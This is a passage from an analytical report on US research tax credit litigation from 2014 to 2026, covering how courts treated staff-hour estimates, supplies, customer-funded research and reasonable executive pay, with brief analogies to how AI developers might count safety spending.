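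Nine months later, the Tax Court accepted estimates from another company that had not tracked its employees' research hours either. Estech Systems (ESI) designed telephone systems for small and midsize businesses and had about 125 employees, including roughly 40 engineers. Its two owners, Eric Suder and Douglas Boyd, claimed about $2.0 million of research credits for 2004 to 2007, and the IRS disallowed the full amount.

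ESI had claimed expenses for 76 projects, and the two sides agreed to try 12 as representative of the rest. Judge Vasquez, in *Suder, Eric G., et al. v. Comm* (2014), found that 11 of the 12 were qualified research and applied that proportion, 91.67 percent, to all 76. The project that did not qualify, Chameleon, let users change the colours, fonts and buttons on their screens, which ESI's own head of product development compared to offering a choice of paint on a car.

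The record included more than 170,000 pages of exhibits and three weeks of testimony. ESI's standard development process produced specifications, circuit diagrams, test data and a searchable database of bug reports. These documents rarely showed how long each person had worked, but they showed engineers trying designs, finding faults and trying again. In one project, ESI planned to run a 50-port telephone system on Linux, discovered that its call software would not work on Linux, and abandoned the project midway.

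The government's technical expert, Charles Jackson, called much of this routine. He testified that he used his knowledge of English to separate routine projects from other projects. He also asserted that half of them only matched products already on the market, but he had not compared any of ESI's circuit boards or code with a competitor's. Vasquez gave his opinion little weight.

Harvey Wende, the head of product development, estimated the hours. He had worked with alliantgroup on a study of the company's claims for 1999 to 2002 and used its spreadsheets as a model. Each year he listed the employees and gave each one a percentage, starting from the previous year's figure and considering whether the person's role had changed. When he did not know someone's work well, he asked them or their supervisor. Most engineers, product managers and testers received 100 percent, but he gave less to people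 who did regular maintenance. Boyd, who mainly ran the business, received 25 percent. A few quality control and shipping staff who occasionally helped with new products received 5 or 10 percent.

Wende thought 80 percent was the right figure for Suder, who spent most of his time on product ideas and personally tested every prototype. To be cautious, Wende put down 75 percent, which kept Suder below the threshold for counting all his wages.

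The government objected that Wende had no training in tax or accounting and that nothing connected the expenses to the research. Judge Vasquez found Wende highly credible after watching him testify for four days. The government called eight former employees, but much of their testimony supported Wende, including on Suder's role in product development. Vasquez accepted the percentages as a reasonable estimate.

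Together, *Shami* and *Suder* establish fairly clearly that an estimate can settle how much qualified work an employee did, but other evidence must first show that the employee did some. Time sheets are not essential. In *Suder*, ESI's documents proved that the research took place, so people who knew the staff could estimate the percentages. In *Shami*, Farouk Systems could prove that its laboratory did research, but it had no reliable evidence that the two men who accounted for most of the money took part.

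The distinction is less clear in practice. Work on a product after it is ready for sale does not qualify, so Vasquez had to decide how much of ESI's bug fixing came after that point. He found that this later work was less than 20 percent of the activities on every project, but he gave no count. That finding was also an estimate, and it helped decide whether the projects qualified. He did not examine whether ESI had counted the same kinds of cost in the earlier years used to calculate its credit, because neither side had argued the point properly.

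Much depends on the trial judge's opinion of the witnesses, which the Fifth Circuit overturns only "in the very rarest of circumstances". Wende was a useful witness because the government could question him under oath and call former colleagues who might contradict him. An AI developer's estimate of its researchers' safety hours would be much weaker evidence if nobody outside the company could test it in the same way.

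In *Suder v. IRS*, a press release from the adviser, alliantgroup, its national director of tax, Steven Miller, called the ruling "undeniably a big win for small and medium businesses". Miller was a former acting head of the IRS. The ruling did help companies without time sheets, but few small companies could afford a three-week trial, and the owners lost much of the money at stake on another issue.

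### How much of an executive's pay can count

That issue was Suder's salary, which made up roughly two-thirds of the wages in ESI's claim. He earned $8.7 million in 2004 and between $10.5 million and $11.0 million in each of the next three years. A correct estimate of the time someone spends on research can still produce an inflated research expense when their salary is that high.

In 1989, after a federal court in Texas held that research deductions did not have to be reasonable in amount, Congress added section 174(e), which limits the deductions to what similar businesses would ordinarily pay for similar work. The House committee was concerned that companies might pass off dividends or gifts as research costs, but it did not want the IRS to use the rule to question whether the research was sensible. The limit also applies to the credit, because research expenses must meet the section 174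 condition to qualify for it.

The question had already come up in *McFerrin*, where the claim included part of a $6.4 million bonus that KMCO had based on its profits and cash flow. Clement held that only the part of the bonus that was reasonable and paid for qualified work could count, and left the trial judge to decide the amount.

In *Suder*, the judge had several reasons to think Suder's pay was too high. By 2004 he was semi-retired and worked 20 to 30 hours a week. His wages were roughly four and a half to six times ESI's ordinary business income. He owned 90 percent of the shares and Boyd owned 10 percent, and their wages were in roughly the same proportion, which suggested that some of the money was a share of the profits. ESI also had no evidence that it had set his pay according to his research.

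Each side called an expert on what a comparable chief executive would earn. The government's economist put the upper limit at about $1.0 million to $1.1 million a year. The owners' pay consultant estimated $11.0 million to $12.8 million, but most of this was royalties, which ESI had never paid Suder. The consultant got the royalty rates from a phone call with a man whose background he could not remember.

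Vasquez rejected the royalties but otherwise preferred the consultant's figures, which placed Suder at the 90th percentile of the market. He set reasonable pay at $2.4 million to $2.6 million a year and counted 75 percent of it, following Wende's estimate. For 2004, this reduced the research expense for Suder from about $6.5 million to $1.8 million. The difference was about half of all the wages ESI had claimed that year, even though the judge had accepted the time estimates.

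He imposed no penalties. The owners had consulted their longtime accountant, who thought Suder's pay was low for a chief executive, and the Tax Court had never before ruled on reasonable pay under section 174(e). He also noted that from 2010 to 2012, companies reported the research credit to the IRS as an uncertain tax position more often than any other.

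## 2019 to 2026: which staff hours count, project by project

The Tax Court accepted one manager's estimates in *Suder* because other evidence showed that ESI's engineers had worked on each product. Between 2019 and 2024, the court ruled against a flour mill, a shipyard, a scoreboard maker and two engineering businesses, in several cases because the company could not show what its staff had done on particular projects. In February 2026, it allowed part of a poultry producer's claim, although the company had no time logs.

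### Performing, supervising and supporting research

A company can count wages for performing research, directly supervising it or directly supporting it. Treasury regulation 1.41-2 gives examples of each. A senior scientist who directs experiments but doesn't carry them out counts as a supervisor. Direct support includes a machinist making a part for an experimental model and a secretary typing laboratory results.

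General administration does not count, even when the administrators belong to the research department. The regulation excludes accountants who track research costs, finance and personnel officers, and caretakers. A worker who cleans the room where an experiment takes place is therefore excluded, although one who cleans the equipment used in it counts.

A job title is often not enough to determine whether someone's hours count as research. A machinist's time stops counting when the next part is for ordinary production, and a manager may spend the morning on an experiment and the afternoon on a budget. An AI developer that reports how many people work on safety would have to make similar distinctions, for example for senior managers and the engineers who maintain shared computing systems.

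### The 80 percent rule in hours

A company can classify all its staff correctly and still lose the claim for a product, because the substantially all rule applies to the research on the product as a whole. Suppose a manufacturer's staff spend 10,000 hours on research for a new machine, and 7,400 of those hours go into a process of experimentation. That is 74 percent, which is below the required 80 percent, so the company can't count any of the hours, including the 7,400 that were experimental.

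The shrink-back rule may let the company keep part of the claim. Suppose 6,000 of the hours went into one subassembly, the gearbox, and 5,100 of these were experimental. That is 85 percent, so the gearbox qualifies. The company can count all 6,000 hours, as long as the other 900 meet the section 174 condition and no exclusion applies. It loses the 4,000 hours spent on the rest of the machine, even though 2,300 of them were experimental.

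If another 600 hours had been experimental, the machine would have reached the 80 percent threshold and the company could have counted up to 10,000 hours instead of 6,000. At $100 an hour, that would add up to $400,000 to its qualified research expenses. A company therefore has a strong reason to classify doubtful hours as experimental when a project is just short of the threshold.

The regulation allows a company to measure the share by hours, by cost, or on any other reasonable basis that it applies consistently. But to use the shrink-back rule, the company needs some way to separate the work on one part from the work on the rest. Neither the owners in *Eustace* nor the poultry producer in 2026 had a way to do this.

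### A flour mill with undated records

Siemer Milling, an Illinois company, claimed research tax credits of $122,424 and $116,246 for its tax years ending in May 2011 and May 2012. It listed four projects for the first year and five for the second, including heating flour to kill bacteria, treating grain with ozone, and using a "Pulsewave" machine, which breaks up grain with shock waves instead of grinding it. Judge Buch of the U.S. Tax Court refused both credits in *Siemer Milling Company v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2019).

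Siemer had test orders, recipes and laboratory results, but many had no date or known author. Its accounting firm had also prepared a study of each year's claim, based on documents and employee interviews. The IRS objected that the studies were hearsay, meaning out-of-court statements offered to prove that their contents are true. Siemer replied that it did not plan to use them that way. The judge therefore admitted the studies, but apart from their wage summaries, they could not be used as evidence that the research had happened as described.

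Of the people who had worked on the projects, only Vernon Tegeler testified. He was Siemer's vice president of production, had been at the company since 1972, and also appeared as its expert. The IRS won without calling an expert to rebut him. Siemer had the burden of proof, so the IRS did not need to show that the work was not research.

According to Bloomberg Tax's news summary *Research Credit Tests Not Proven* (2019), Siemer failed each of the four conditions on at least one project. For example, Siemer had milled new varieties of wheat and shared the results with breeders and customers, but it did not establish which product or process of its own it was trying to develop. It also said it wanted to find out whether the Pulsewave machine could run faster than 3,600 revolutions per minute, but the manufacturer had already given it data from tests at 5,000.

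Siemer's figures for past research were weak too. Before the studies, it calculated its base amount with a fixed-base percentage of 3 percent. Afterwards it used 0.2 percent, which its accountants derived partly from employees' estimates because the company could not find the relevant records. For every $100 million of average receipts, that change cuts the base amount from $3 million to $200,000, before the minimum base applies.

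### A shipyard's hours

Little Sandy Coal claimed a research credit of $1,141,713 for the year ending June 2014 for 11 vessels developed by its subsidiary, Corn Island Shipyard. The IRS disallowed the credit, assessed $324,529 of additional tax and sought a penalty of $64,910, according to the opinion reproduced in Tax Notes' *Tanker, Dry Dock Development Not Qualified for Research Credits*. The Tax Court's 2021 decision concerned two of the vessels, a tank barge and a dry dock.

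The yard had never built a dry dock before. The company argued that more than 80 percent of each vessel was new, so at least 80 percent of the work must have been experimentation. A federal trial court in Texas had used novelty this way in an earlier case, *Trinity Industries*. The Tax Court refused the credit. Novelty is weak evidence of how people spent their time, since a new design can take a few months of experiments followed by a year of ordinary welding.

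According to the accounting firm EY, the judge also held that "research activities" did not include supervising or supporting research, so the company could not count the hours of the production staff who built the vessels to reach 80 percent.

The Seventh Circuit disagreed with him on this point in March 2023. It said that work by employees who supported the research could count towards the test as a matter of law, as the law firm Miller Canfield explained in *Seventh Circuit Decision Complicates Documentation of Research Activities for Tax Credit Purposes* (2023). The company still lost, because it had offered no "principled way" to work out which part of its employees' activities belonged to a process of experimentation, according to Justia's case summary, *Little Sandy Coal Co., Inc v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2023).

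A favourable rule did not help, because including more staff helps only a company that can prove what those staff were doing. Suppose engineers spend 1,000 research hours on a vessel, 700 of them on experimentation, and shipyard workers spend 4,000 hours building it as an experimental model. If only the engineers count, the share is 70 percent and the vessel fails. If the workers count too and the company can prove that 3,600 of their hours were part of the experimentation, the share rises to 86 percent. If it can prove only 1,000, the share drops to 34 percent.

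The appeals court suggested a remedy in a sentence that advisers have often repeated: "Something more, such as documentation of time spent on such activities, is necessary." The Journal of Accountancy's *Life After Little Sandy*, an advertising supplement, quotes it as a requirement for adequate proof. The words "such as" leave room for ways to prove the share other than time records.

### A president, and some ordinary engineering

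Nevco, which makes scoreboards for sports venues, had the same difficulty with one man's pay. The IRS accepted the wages of Nevco's engineering department for 2014 and 2015. RSM's *R&D continues its losing streak in court* (2023) reports that the IRS disputed the wages of Gary Robert, the president and chief operating officer, because Nevco had counted 65 percent of his salary and bonuses as research. The company's credits for the two years were $68,263 and $141,945, according to *Tax Court sides with IRS in R&D credit claim* by the credit adviser Swanson Reed.

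Robert had no written record of how he spent his time. In *Moore v. Commissioner* (2023), Judge Colvin of the Tax Court found that the evidence did not establish what share of it went to research or direct supervision. Even if Robert had done some qualified work on three of the products, Colvin wrote, the court had "no basis for estimating" how much. The Seventh Circuit affirmed in 2024. Nevco had a stronger case than Farouk Systems did in *Shami*, because a president could plausibly take part in product development, but it lacked testimony comparable to that in *Suder*.

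The U.S. Tax Court's *Mark Betz and Christine Betz v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2023) was more about the nature of the work. The company, which had long experience of meeting manufacturers' specifications, designed and supplied air pollution control systems and claimed the credit for 19 projects in 2014. For one system, an oxidizer, the court held that any uncertainty about the design ended once the company had taken detailed measurements and done the calculations that fixed the oxidizer's size and features. Not knowing the result of a calculation in advance does not alone make the calculation an experiment. The court also treated minor changes to suit a customer's site as adaptation, which the credit excludes.

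These decisions made the credit harder to win but did not change its definition much. The Seventh Circuit disagreed with the Tax Court on only one legal question about staff, and on that question it sided with the company. The cases are a poor guide to claims in general because they include only disputes that neither the IRS nor the company was willing to settle.

### Seven trials on chickens

Judge Greaves of the Tax Court ruled against an engineering firm in *Phoenix Design Group, Inc. v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2024). Just over a year later, in the poultry case, *Gary C. George and Robin A. George v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2026), he went through the company's seven claimed trials one at a time.

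George's of Missouri, which raises chickens for meat, claimed no research credit on its original returns for 2012 to 2014. In August 2014, after a recommendation from its accountants, it hired alliantgroup, the consultancy that had worked for the companies in *McFerrin*, *Shami* and *Suder*. The consultants interviewed staff, matched spreadsheets of feed costs to the trials they had identified, and prepared the figures for amended returns.

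The taxpayers claimed the credit only for feed, because they had decided that working out which wages qualified would take more effort than it was worth. The IRS argued that a company could not claim research supplies without also claiming the wages of the people who did the research. Judge Greaves found no such rule in the statute. He still had to decide whether at least 80 percent of the staff's research activities were experimental, because the supplies qualified only if the research did.

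The table lists what the company said it had tested and what the judge concluded about it. Some trials covered several treatments or years, so they have more than one row.

| Trial | What the company said it tested | Feed costs allowed | Deciding evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salinomycin, 2012 | A higher dose of a drug against a gut parasite, with other drugs | None | Recipes showed the usual dose |
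| HatchPak and Tylan, 2012 | A vaccine against the parasite, with an antibiotic for its side effects | $5,115,281 | Specially numbered recipes matched the flocks |
| HatchPak and Tylan, 2013 | The same treatment again | None for this trial | The 2012 results had answered the question |
| Floramax, 2012–2013 | A probiotic in drinking water | None | No record identified the flocks |
| Sporulin and Calsporin, 2013 | Two probiotics in feed | $7,280,578 | Recipes and dates matched the flocks |
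| Phytase, 2012 | Varying doses of a digestive enzyme | None | Recipes showed a constant dose |
| LT vaccine, 2012–2013 | New ways to give a vaccine against a respiratory disease | None | Nobody could date the trials |
| LT vaccine, 2014 | A milder vaccine before the standard one | $1,521,039 | A dated protocol covered six contracts |
| Vaxxitek, 2012–2014 | Lower doses of a vaccine against an immune disease | None | No record of the doses or flocks |
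| Ross 708, 2014 | A different breed | $398,520 | The breed had its own code in the records |

The feed recipes damaged the claim more than any witness did. The company said its nutritionist had varied the dose of phytase to find the most effective one, and it included the feed for flocks under 232 contracts in its claim. But every recipe from the supposed trial contained 0.4 pounds of phytase per ton, well within the range the company had used since 2010. Greaves could not even conclude that the trial had taken place. The company had written the recipes so its mills would mix the right feed, years before anyone used them to check a tax claim.

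Similar records supported the company's claim for the HatchPak trial. Chickens in the trial could not receive certain drugs that would have inactivated the vaccine, so the nutritionist gave their feed recipes numbers in the 800s. The judge compared those recipes with the dates when each flock was growing and with testimony that the trial had taken place on farms with ties to the company. All 14 contracts in the claim matched. He could also verify the cost, because the company tracked each flock's feed to pay the farmers who raised the birds.

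The company repeated the treatment in 2013, and it failed. Its lawyers argued that the failure proved the outcome had been uncertain. Greaves disagreed, because uncertainty must exist when the work begins. The 2012 flocks had gained more weight, and the company's veterinarian testified that the treatment had "worked like a charm". Greaves took a strict view of a single season's results, since scientists often repeat a successful experiment to see whether the result holds. The ruling had little effect on the company's claim, because 18 of the 20 contracts in the repeat trial were also in the Sporulin or Calsporin trials, and the judge allowed their feed on that basis.

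There is stronger evidence that the LT vaccine trials took place. Witnesses said field staff attached laser pointers to the leaf blowers they used to spray the vaccine, to see where it went. When that did not help, the staff turned off the chickens' water to make them thirsty and then put the vaccine in their drinking lines. The company found that this produced more even immunity. But no witness could say whether the tests took place in 2012 or 2013, and the company had claimed the credit for both years. Without dates, the judge could not tell what the staff already knew when they began, so he allowed no credit for the trials, even though they may well have been research.

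For the later LT trial, the company claimed flocks under 133 contracts. The only document from the time was a vaccine protocol dated 2 September 2014. Under it, all large chickens in a certain area, and some small ones, would receive the milder vaccine first. Only 24 of the contracts began after that date, and only six of those were for large chickens. Greaves allowed those six.

The IRS had opposed the trials that Greaves allowed, arguing that there could be no uncertainty about products already on sale. But the experts for both sides agreed that a manufacturer's tests in clean laboratories do not predict what happens on commercial farms. The IRS also objected that some trials had no control group, and Greaves accepted the company's past data from the same farms as a comparison. The IRS called the monitoring routine data collection, which the credit excludes, but staff had examined more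 dead birds than usual and analysed the results in ways they normally did not.

The government's expert, Elizabeth Bobeck of Iowa State University, had read only alliantgroup's two reports. She concluded that they contained too little information to show that the company had followed the scientific method, and the company's own expert agreed. Greaves said this was irrelevant because he had to judge what the company did, not how well its consultants described it. He applied the same reasoning against the company, giving no weight to alliantgroup's list of the flocks in a trial when nobody could explain how alliantgroup had identified them.

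### Whether the records must date from the time

Advisers commonly tell companies that courts now insist on contemporaneous records. The accounting firm KPMG (2026) wrote that the findings in *George* "turned entirely on the quality of the taxpayer's documentation" and called such records "paramount". This fairly describes most of the outcome. Greaves could connect the claimed flocks to documents from the time in every trial he allowed. He did not accept testimony alone where it conflicted with the recipes, or where nothing else identified the flocks.

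But the decision does not support a general requirement for contemporaneous research records. The repeat of the HatchPak trial failed because of what the company already knew, not because documents were missing. Greaves also restated the existing rules on records and estimates, including the *Cohan* rule, without tightening them. The IRS argued that *Little Sandy Coal* required the company to document its employees' hours. Greaves replied that the shipyard in that case had tried to prove its share of experimental work from the novelty of its vessels, whereas this company had offered testimony and documents about the work itself. He was satisfied, even without "the mathematical precision that contemporaneous time logs would provide", that the work had passed the 80 percent threshold.

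He relied on feed recipes, cost ledgers, a vaccine protocol and a report from a university processing plant, none of which was a log of research hours. He needed some record from the time that referred to particular flocks, and a witness who could explain it. That standard is looser than the advisers' warnings suggest, but it suits a business that already tracks each flock's costs to a fraction of a penny. A company whose only expense is its engineers' time may have no comparable records, so the advice to record hours makes more sense there.

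### Three missing years

The company had no figures for its research expenses from 2009 to 2011, which it needed for the credit formula. Alliantgroup calculated that research feed had made up 10.23 percent of all feed costs from 2012 to 2014, and assumed the same percentage for the earlier years.

Judge Greaves rejected this estimate for two reasons. The percentage came from the consultants' claims for the later years, most of which he had just disallowed. More importantly, there was no evidence of how much research the company had done in the earlier years. The board minutes had only a few words on a comparison of breeds and some work on ventilation. Two specialists had tried to stop an outbreak of a growth disorder between 2010 and 2012, and he thought this could well have been research. But neither could say how many flocks were involved, and one could not name the farms.

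He therefore treated the company as having no qualified research expenses in those three years, so the 6 percent rate applied. On the $5.1 million allowed for 2012, the credit is about $307,000. If the company had proved $1 million of research in each of the earlier years, the 14 percent formula would have given it about $646,000. The three-year periods before 2013 and 2014 also included 2011, so the missing evidence reduced the rate for all three claims.

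### Relying on an adviser

The IRS asked for penalties of $106,063 for 2014 and $95,256 for 2016, a year in which the Georges had used credit carried forward from 2014. Greaves refused both, because a taxpayer can avoid this kind of penalty by relying on professional advice. The adviser must be competent, and the taxpayer must supply the necessary and accurate information and actually rely on the advice in good faith.

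He found that the Georges met all three conditions. The accounting firm that recommended alliantgroup had worked with the family business for more than 50 years. The consultants had open access to the company's books and staff, and the company filed credit forms identical to the ones the consultants had prepared. The IRS pointed out that the company seemed to have amended its returns before the final reports existed. Greaves answered that advice does not have to be a report, and that the consultants had been in constant contact with the company and its accountants.

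The harder case for the Georges to answer was *Betz*, whose owners had also used alliantgroup. The court had said in a footnote that the owners' apparent reliance on the firm was inconsistent with ordinary business care and prudence, and the IRS wanted Greaves to conclude the same about the Georges. He declined to read the footnote as a rule that relying on alliantgroup could never be reasonable. He thought the Georges' circumstances were closer to those in *Suder*, where the two sides had argued the issue fully and the court had excused the owners. Of the two decisions, only *Suder* existed when the Georges took the advice. In *Siemer*, the Tax Court had also excused a company that relied on its accountants.

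There is a good case for this leniency. Greaves called the research credit one of the most complex provisions in the tax code, and it would be harsh to punish a chicken farmer for trusting specialists. But the Georges paid no penalty even though the court disallowed about 77 percent of the expenses they claimed. If a company can expect the same treatment, an ambitious claim prepared by a reputable adviser risks little money beyond interest and the cost of defending it. *Betz* shows that this protection is not automatic, and a company that hired the same adviser after that decision could no longer say that *Suder* was the only precedent.

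## 2009 to 2026: supplies, paid-for research and rented computers

The feed in *George* went to chickens that the company would presumably have raised and sold without any research. For costs like this, an examiner has to ask whether the company would have spent the money anyway. The examiner also has to ask whether a company paid for the research it did for a customer, and whether a lease of computers is really a purchase.

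### Materials for goods the company sells

Section 41 covers "any amount paid or incurred for supplies used in the conduct of qualified research". Union Carbide, a chemical company, relied on this wording after running three trials at two plants in Hahnville, Louisiana, in 1994 and 1995. The plants kept making chemicals for sale throughout.

In one trial, the company tried to reduce coke, a by-product that damages the furnaces used to make ethylene and lowers their output. It twice treated the furnace coils with a compound developed by Amoco, made a normal amount of ethylene each time, and concluded that the treatment didn't help. In another, it made polyethylene with a new catalyst, UCAT-J, but stopped after 19 runs because of operating problems and too much substandard plastic. In the third, it spent two weeks testing whether sodium borohydride would remove an impurity from crude butadiene.

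Union Carbide claimed the cost of everything that went into the products during the trials, not just the extra compounds. In 2009, the Tax Court issued a 298-page opinion on the claim. According to Mondaq's *US Tax Court Provides Further Guidance on Research Credit Claims*, the court examined about $55 million of the more than $200 million in additional expenses the company claimed, and found that $1,045 qualified. It accepted the coke and catalyst trials as qualified research, but held that raw materials the company would have bought anyway were, at best, an indirect cost of that research. It rejected the butadiene trial as qualified research because the company had not analysed or compared the data afterwards.

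The company appealed and lost. In the Second Circuit's *Union Carbide v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2012), Judge Korman wrote that paying a credit for supplies the company would have used even without the research "simply creates an unintended windfall". He noted that the title of section 41 refers to *increasing* research. A Treasury regulation also excludes "indirect research expenditures" but doesn't define them. He accepted the definition in the IRS's brief, which covered any supply cost a company would have had without the research.

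The two readings can produce very different credits. Suppose a plant uses $10 million of raw materials and $50,000 of a new catalyst during a trial, and sells its output as usual. At the 14 percent rate, counting both supplies adds about $1.4 million to that year's credit, 28 times what the company spent on the catalyst. Counting only the catalyst adds $7,000.

Union Carbide's best argument was that it had to run its processes for long periods to test the improvements, as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Union Carbide Co. v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* explains, and could not run them without raw materials. The statute uses the words "any amount" and has no exception for materials that end up in a product. Judge Pooler, who agreed with the result, thought Congress "may well have intended" to cover such supplies but had not written the statute precisely enough to require it.

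The IRS's position is also inconsistent. Engineers' wages count, and nobody asks whether the company would have employed them without the research project. The credit formula is supposed to remove ordinary spending by comparing each year with past years. That works less well for raw materials, because a company that runs large production trials in one year and none in the next can report a big increase in research without buying anything extra.

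The company also weakened its case by claiming so much. A commentator quoted in International Tax Review's *Manufacturers hit by US ruling in Union Carbide R&D case* said the company should have made a good-faith effort to separate the supplies consumed by the research from those in the finished goods. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2013, according to Accounting Today's *Supreme Court Declines Review of Union Carbide R&D Tax Credit Case*.

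Similarly, an AI developer that runs a safety experiment while training a commercial model could report either the cost of the whole training run as safety spending or only the cost the experiment added.

### When the product is the experiment

In 2014, the Treasury made it easier to count production costs as research costs when it revised the regulations on research deductions under section 174. Under those rules, as Tidgren notes, a "product" includes a *pilot model*, which is a version made to resolve uncertainty about the product. A pilot model can be a full working version, and the cost of making it remains a research cost even if the company later sells it. A manufacturer can therefore build the first machine of a new design to find out whether the design works, treat the materials as research supplies, and still sell the machine.

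Which supplies count depends on what the company is trying to improve. If a chemical company tests a new catalyst for making the same plastic, it can count only the extra supplies the test required, under *Union Carbide*. If it makes a batch of a new plastic to test the plastic itself, the batch may be a pilot model, and all its ingredients may count. In *George*, the judge treated the experimental chickens as pilot models, so the company could count all the feed for the flocks he allowed.

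*J.G. Boswell v. Commissioner* may settle how broadly *Union Carbide* applies. Boswell grows cotton, tomatoes and other crops, and it claimed the research credit for experiments to improve their quality and yield. The IRS relied on *Union Carbide* to refuse most of the claim. In 2022, the Tax Court declined to decide the case without a trial because it needed to know which experiments were meant to improve a product and which were meant to improve only a process. Roberson and colleagues report that the court also rejected the IRS's attempt to exclude all ordinary production costs even when the research was about the product.

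The trial took place in November 2025, and both sides filed briefs in March and April 2026. The IRS argues that Boswell's products are the goods it sells, such as cotton lint and tomato paste, and that research on the plants is research on a process because Boswell doesn't sell them. Boswell replies that a business component can also be something a company uses in its own business, and that it kept its trials separate from commercial production.

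Boswell has the stronger argument about wording, since the statute covers products that a company uses but doesn't sell. It is less clear that a tomato plant is a product rather than a step in making tomato paste. The chickens in *George* were an easier case because they were much closer to what the company sold.

Boswell also argues that all the supplies should count even if its trials concerned a process. The National Association of Manufacturers (2026) and the American Chemistry Council filed a brief supporting this argument. They point out that the IRS changed its reasoning between the two *Union Carbide* courts, and that the agency's definition of indirect costs first appeared in its lawyers' appeal brief. The Second Circuit deferred to that definition under a doctrine that the Supreme Court narrowed in *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019). In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme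 Court also stopped requiring courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute.

These are good reasons to reconsider the Second Circuit's reasoning, but a court could still reach the same result based on the credit's purpose. The Tax Court had not decided *Boswell* when Roberson and colleagues published their article in June 2026. The judge in *Boswell* is Greaves, who also decided *George*.

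### Research that a customer pays for

The credit excludes research "to the extent funded by any grant, contract, or otherwise by another person". Under Treasury regulation 1.41-4A(d), whether research counts as funded depends on the contract's terms for payment and for rights to the results.

| Payment depends on success | Contractor keeps substantial rights | What the contractor can count |
|---|---|---|
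| Yes | Yes | All its qualified research expenses |
| No | Yes | Only expenses above what the customer pays |
| Yes or no | No | Nothing |

In *Smith v. Commissioner* (2026), Judge Weiler of the U.S. Tax Court reviewed the leading cases on customer-funded research. In *Fairchild Industries* (1995), a contractor had to meet more than 1,000 pages of technical specifications and had no right to payment until it succeeded in each phase. The Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit held that the customer had not funded the research, because the contractor would bear the cost if it failed. In *Lockheed Martin* (2000), the same court held that a contractor keeps substantial rights if it can use the results in its business without paying for them, even if the customer can use them too. The experience its staff gain does not by itself amount to substantial rights.

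The exclusion gives the credit to whoever risks money on the research. A contractor that gets paid whether or not the research succeeds doesn't need a tax credit as an incentive.

Contractors with fixed fees object that they do take a risk, because if a design fails, they have to spend more hours on it for the same money. In *Geosyntec* (2015), another appeals court rejected this argument, holding that the cost of doing the work is different from the risk that the research will fail. The distinction is hard to defend in economic terms, since the loss from failed research often consists of extra unpaid hours. But a contractor can also overrun because it made a bad estimate or managed the project poorly, and an examiner would find it much easier to read the payment clause than to separate these causes.

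*Meyer, Borgman & Johnson v. Commissioner* (2024) made the rule harder for design firms to satisfy. The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that clients had funded the firm's research even though its building designs had to comply with all relevant codes, be structurally sound without excessive engineering, and be detailed enough for a contractor to build from. The court distinguished successful performance, measured against detailed criteria in the contract, from proper performance, meaning competent work free of negligence. A firm that promises only proper performance gets paid for competent work even if its new idea fails.

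### Six skyscraper and city contracts

The partners in *Smith* owned Adrian Smith + Gordon Gill Architecture, a Chicago firm that designs very tall buildings. The firm claimed research credits of $3,134,318 for 2008, $557,455 for 2009 and $515,463 for 2010. The IRS accepted that the firm's projects met the four-part test, so the court had to decide only who had funded the research and whether the partners' pay for 2008 was reasonable. The two sides agreed to try six of the 48 projects.

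All six were in the Gulf. One contract, for the Atrium City Tower in Dubai, had a fee of about $298 million for three linked towers, the tallest about 1,000 metres high. Another had a fee of about $29 million for the Kingdom Tower in Saudi Arabia, which was to be the world's tallest building.

Each client had to approve one phase of the design before the next could begin, and the partners argued that this made their contracts like the one in *Fairchild*. Weiler disagreed because the contracts generally required professional care but didn't set detailed standards for success or make payment depend on approval. Most tied payments to monthly invoices or to the percentage of work completed. One contract, for the headquarters of Masdar, an energy company in Abu Dhabi, did require "zero carbon emissions", but he found even this too general. That seems strict, because an engineer could test a design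 against a target of zero.

Clients abandoned several of the projects and settled with the firm for part of its fee. Weiler held that this was a lost opportunity for profit, not the kind of risk the regulation addresses. His reasoning makes sense here, because a client can run out of money or change its plans whether or not the research worked.

The firm did better on the second question, having kept substantial rights in four of the six projects. The Kingdom Tower contract and one other made the designs the client's "absolute property" and barred the firm from reusing them without written permission. The original Atrium City Tower contract also required permission, but a settlement signed 16 months later, in December 2009, let the firm keep the copyright and so changed how the research counted for tax.

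For those four projects, the firm can count only the research expenses that exceed the client's payments. If a client pays $10 million, the firm can count $2 million if it spends $12 million on research, and nothing if it spends $6 million. A profitable contract usually leaves no excess, and the firm reported $57.0 million of ordinary business income in 2008, so the reduced credits may be small or zero. Weiler did not have enough evidence to calculate them, so he left the two sides to work out the amounts and apply the results proportionally to the other 42 projects.

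This helps explain why advisers described the decision so differently on the day it came out. Reddington (2026), in *United States Tax Court Delivers Important R&D Credit Win for Architectural Innovation*, called it a significant win for taxpayers and wrote that he had litigated the case. KPMG's headline in *U.S. Tax Court* (2026) said the court had "largely denied" the credits. KPMG's description looks closer to the likely financial result, though the result won't be certain until the parties finish the calculation. Miller & Chevalier, in *Tax Court Denies Taxpayers' Regulatory Challenge*, expects further disputes over the amounts and possibly an appeal to the Seventh Circuit.

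The partners had also used *Loper Bright* to challenge the regulation, arguing that "funded" should mean a sum of money set aside for a specific objective. Weiler answered that earlier decisions upholding the regulation still stood, and that the Treasury's reading was persuasive because it had been consistent for about 35 years. This reasoning is only limited help to the IRS in *Boswell*, because the IRS's definition of indirect costs comes from a legal brief, whereas the Treasury wrote the two funding questions into a regulation.

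The partners won completely on the question of their pay, which could matter a great deal if any credit remains. The two sides had already agreed on the shares of the partners' time that went to research. Applying those shares to the pay the firm reported for the three men gives about $24 million of research wages for 2008, compared with about $2.5 million using the pay the government's expert considered reasonable.

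Weiler used the Seventh Circuit's "independent investor" test, which presumes that pay is reasonable if an outside investor would still have earned an unusually high return. The government's expert calculated a return of 939 percent on average equity of only $545,000. A design firm can pass this test easily because it needs little capital. In *Suder*, which fell under the Fifth Circuit, the court had instead compared the owner's pay with market rates and cut it heavily. How much research spending a company can report therefore depends partly on which appeals court covers its location.

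### Computers that belong to someone else

The original 1981 credit covered rent for any personal property used in research, including laboratory equipment. Congress narrowed this to computers in 1986. The Tax Adviser's *R&D credits and the computer rental rules time forgot* explains that computers were then large and expensive, and Congress wanted to help small businesses that could not afford their own.

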